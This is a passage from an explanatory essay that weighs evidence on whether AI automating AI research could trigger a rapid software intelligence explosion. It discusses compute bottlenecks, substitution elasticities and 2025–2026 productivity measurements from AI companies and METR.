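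The value of *r* must eventually fall as software approaches the limit of what a given machine can do. Eth and Davidson expect that limit to be far off, because humans seem to learn with so little computation. If a brain performs 10¹⁵ operations per second, thirty years of growing up and education take about 10²⁴ operations. Developers were already using close to 10²⁶ to train their largest models. Yudkowsky had imagined a similar hundredfold surplus in 1998, but in the computation needed to run an AI, not to train one.

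In Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden later estimated the size of the jump. They gave about a 60 percent chance that it would compress more than three years of AI progress into one year, and about a 20 percent chance that it would compress more than ten. Their model allows for AI researchers duplicating one another's work, and for progress slowing as it approaches the limits. By these estimates, very rapid improvement is likely once AI can do all the research, but something like Yudkowsky's week is unlikely.

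### Whether research needs more chips

Every estimate of *r* in the table comes from a period in which computers were improving quickly. Researchers test their ideas by training models, and more chips allow more tests. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI used only about a tenth of its research computing in 2024 for the final training of its products, and the rest for experiments and other development work. If much of the progress credited to people in these estimates came from added computing power, a million AIs doing research with a fixed number of chips would accomplish much less than *r* suggests. The AIs would also have to run on some of the chips needed for experiments.

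Economists express this with the elasticity of substitution, usually written σ, which measures how easily one input can replace another. In a standard model that gives researchers and experimental computing equal weight, the speed of research is:

speed = (½*L*^ρ + ½*E*^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/σ

*L* is the amount of research labour and *E* the computing available for experiments, both starting at 1. The equal weights are only an illustration. With *E* fixed, a thousandfold increase in labour gives these results:

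| σ | Research speed with 1,000 times the labour | Highest possible speed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.0 times | 2 times |
| 0.8 | 8.3 times | 16 times |
| 1 | 32 times | no limit |
| 2 | 266 times | no limit |

If σ is below 1, fixed hardware eventually stops research from accelerating, though research may become much faster first. At a σ of 0.5, research can at most double in speed, however many AIs take part.

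Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure σ in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), using data on four leading AI companies. One version of their model implied that labour and computing replace each other easily. Another, which accounted for experiments growing with the largest models, implied that they hardly replace each other at all. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), by Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues including Whitfill and Wu, calls these findings inconclusive.

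Eth and Davidson offer several replies to the objection. More efficient software reduces the computing each experiment needs, so a fixed number of chips can run more of them. Researchers can also learn from small experiments, and OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computing. Plentiful AI workers could check every experiment for mistakes before running it and stop it as soon as the result was clear. They could also work on problems that need little computing, such as better instructions for existing models. Eth and Davidson even consider a return to designing programs directly, as Yudkowsky intended to do in 2000, because learning from data became dominant while chips were getting cheaper and researchers were not.

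The replies are plausible, but Eth and Davidson acknowledge that as the best models grow, the smallest informative experiment may grow with them. The transformer gained most of its advantage over older networks at large scale, so tests on small models would have understated its value. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the problem with an extreme formula, in which an AI's capability equals its training computing multiplied by either the quality of its algorithms or its training computing, whichever is smaller. With ten units of computing, improving the algorithms from 1 to 10 raises capability from 10 to 100, but improving them from 10 to 1,000 leaves it at 100 unless computing also increases.

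They also point out that researchers may have found algorithms suited to large machines because their machines kept getting larger. If the hardware stopped growing, researchers would have more reason to look for algorithms that suit the machines they had. Historical data can't settle this, because no leading AI company has yet had to work for years with a fixed number of chips.

Training time is another limit. If every new generation takes three months to train, an AI can have only four successors a year, however fast it thinks. Developers could use better algorithms to shorten training, but that would leave less of the gain for making the next model more capable. In July 2026 Phil Trammell argued in a report for Epoch AI that such limits on working in parallel could delay a singularity even after AI does all the research. In 2010 Sandberg had made a similar point about human researchers.

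### The speed-up so far

By 2026 AI was doing enough of the work at AI companies for researchers to start directly measuring how it affected the pace of AI research. Cunningham and colleagues, who include economists and researchers at the evaluation group METR, asked whether better AI now speeds up that research enough to keep progress accelerating without more people or chips. They measured capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests into one score. In their example, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7.

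Cunningham and colleagues note that algorithmic efficiency and research effort had both been growing about threefold a year, so a given percentage increase in effort seems to produce an equal percentage increase in efficiency. This corresponds to an *r* of 1, the bottom of Eth and Davidson's range. The value is this low partly because Cunningham and colleagues count experimental computing as research effort. Doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 points to a model's score. To sustain the acceleration, those 4.5 points must roughly double research effort, so each point must raise it by about 15 percent.

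Nobody has measured the gain well, so Cunningham and colleagues made a rough estimate from Anthropic's figures. In February 2025, when Anthropic released its programming assistant Claude Code, there was no clear evidence that AI made engineers more productive. By the spring of 2026 the best models scored about 16 points higher, and Anthropic's staff reported in a survey that Claude models made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 percent per point. At that rate, doubling efficiency raises research effort by only 48 percent, so the loop would die away by itself. To meet the threshold, staff would have had to become more than nine times as productive over the same period.

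Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, and there is good reason to distrust it. In a 2025 experiment by METR, experienced programmers took 19 percent longer on tasks when they could use AI, but believed afterwards that it had made them about 20 percent faster. In METR's survey in early 2026, technical workers reported working 1.4 to 2 times as fast with AI. A twofold gain over the same 16 points is only about 4 percent per point.

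Other figures from the companies show growing use but are hard to convert into research speed. Anthropic reported that its engineers added about eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but this doesn't necessarily mean they made eight times as many discoveries. Anthropic also compared AI and human choices about the next step in a research project. Its Mythos Preview model made the better choice 64 percent of the time in April 2026, up from 50 percent for the models of 2025. OpenAI said in July that the share of its research computing devoted to AI programming assistants had grown a hundredfold in six months, which shows that it valued them but not how much they sped up the research.

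The conclusion that the loop is too weak depends heavily on one input. Cunningham and colleagues use an estimate that algorithmic efficiency grows threefold a year, but they also cite a more recent estimate, by Anson Ho of Epoch AI, of tenfold a year for all kinds of software improvement together. With that figure and everything else unchanged, the threshold falls from about 15 percent a point to about 7, which is below their estimate of 9. But efficiency has grown only about 1.5-fold a year for small models, and if that is a better guide to progress on fixed hardware, the threshold rises above 40 percent. The gain per point is probably also increasing, since recent improvements in AI have helped researchers much more than early ones did. So little is known about the loop that the calculation is weak evidence of which side of the threshold it is on.

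Even a loop that passed the threshold might soon fall below it again. Suppose two processes each account for half of the computing a model needs, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI cut that process's computing to zero, the total would only halve, so Amdahl's law also applies to research. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where checking results takes little computing, as in making existing code run faster, and less with new designs that take an expensive training run to test. They therefore think progress may come in spurts, and that AI might become much better at improving AI before it becomes equally useful for other work.

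*From Grind to Grasp* (October 2026) proposes a stricter test than productivity. An AI has to help produce a successor that can make a further improvement of similar size with less work, or a larger one with the same resources, and this has to continue over a series of successors. An assistant that makes programmers four times as fast would fail if the next improvement were no easier for its successor to make. Progress could still speed up for other reasons, as it did after the invention of printing, when more people could build on shared results.

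Forecasters disagree about how soon an acceleration might come. In August 2025 METR published a survey that asked about the growth of effective computing, which combines hardware with software efficiency. The median expert gave a 20 percent chance that its growth rate would triple by 2029, and the median superforecaster, a person with a strong record of predicting events, gave 8 percent. In May 2026 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a 60 percent chance that an AI able to build its own successor would exist by the end of 2028. These predictions concern different events, and Clark's could come true without any acceleration if the successor were only slightly better.

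AI companies could answer part of the question themselves. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that companies give research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing and compare how much each team achieves. Since this would be expensive, they also suggest asking research managers how much more progress their teams would make with twice as many people and the same chips, or with twice as many chips and the same people.
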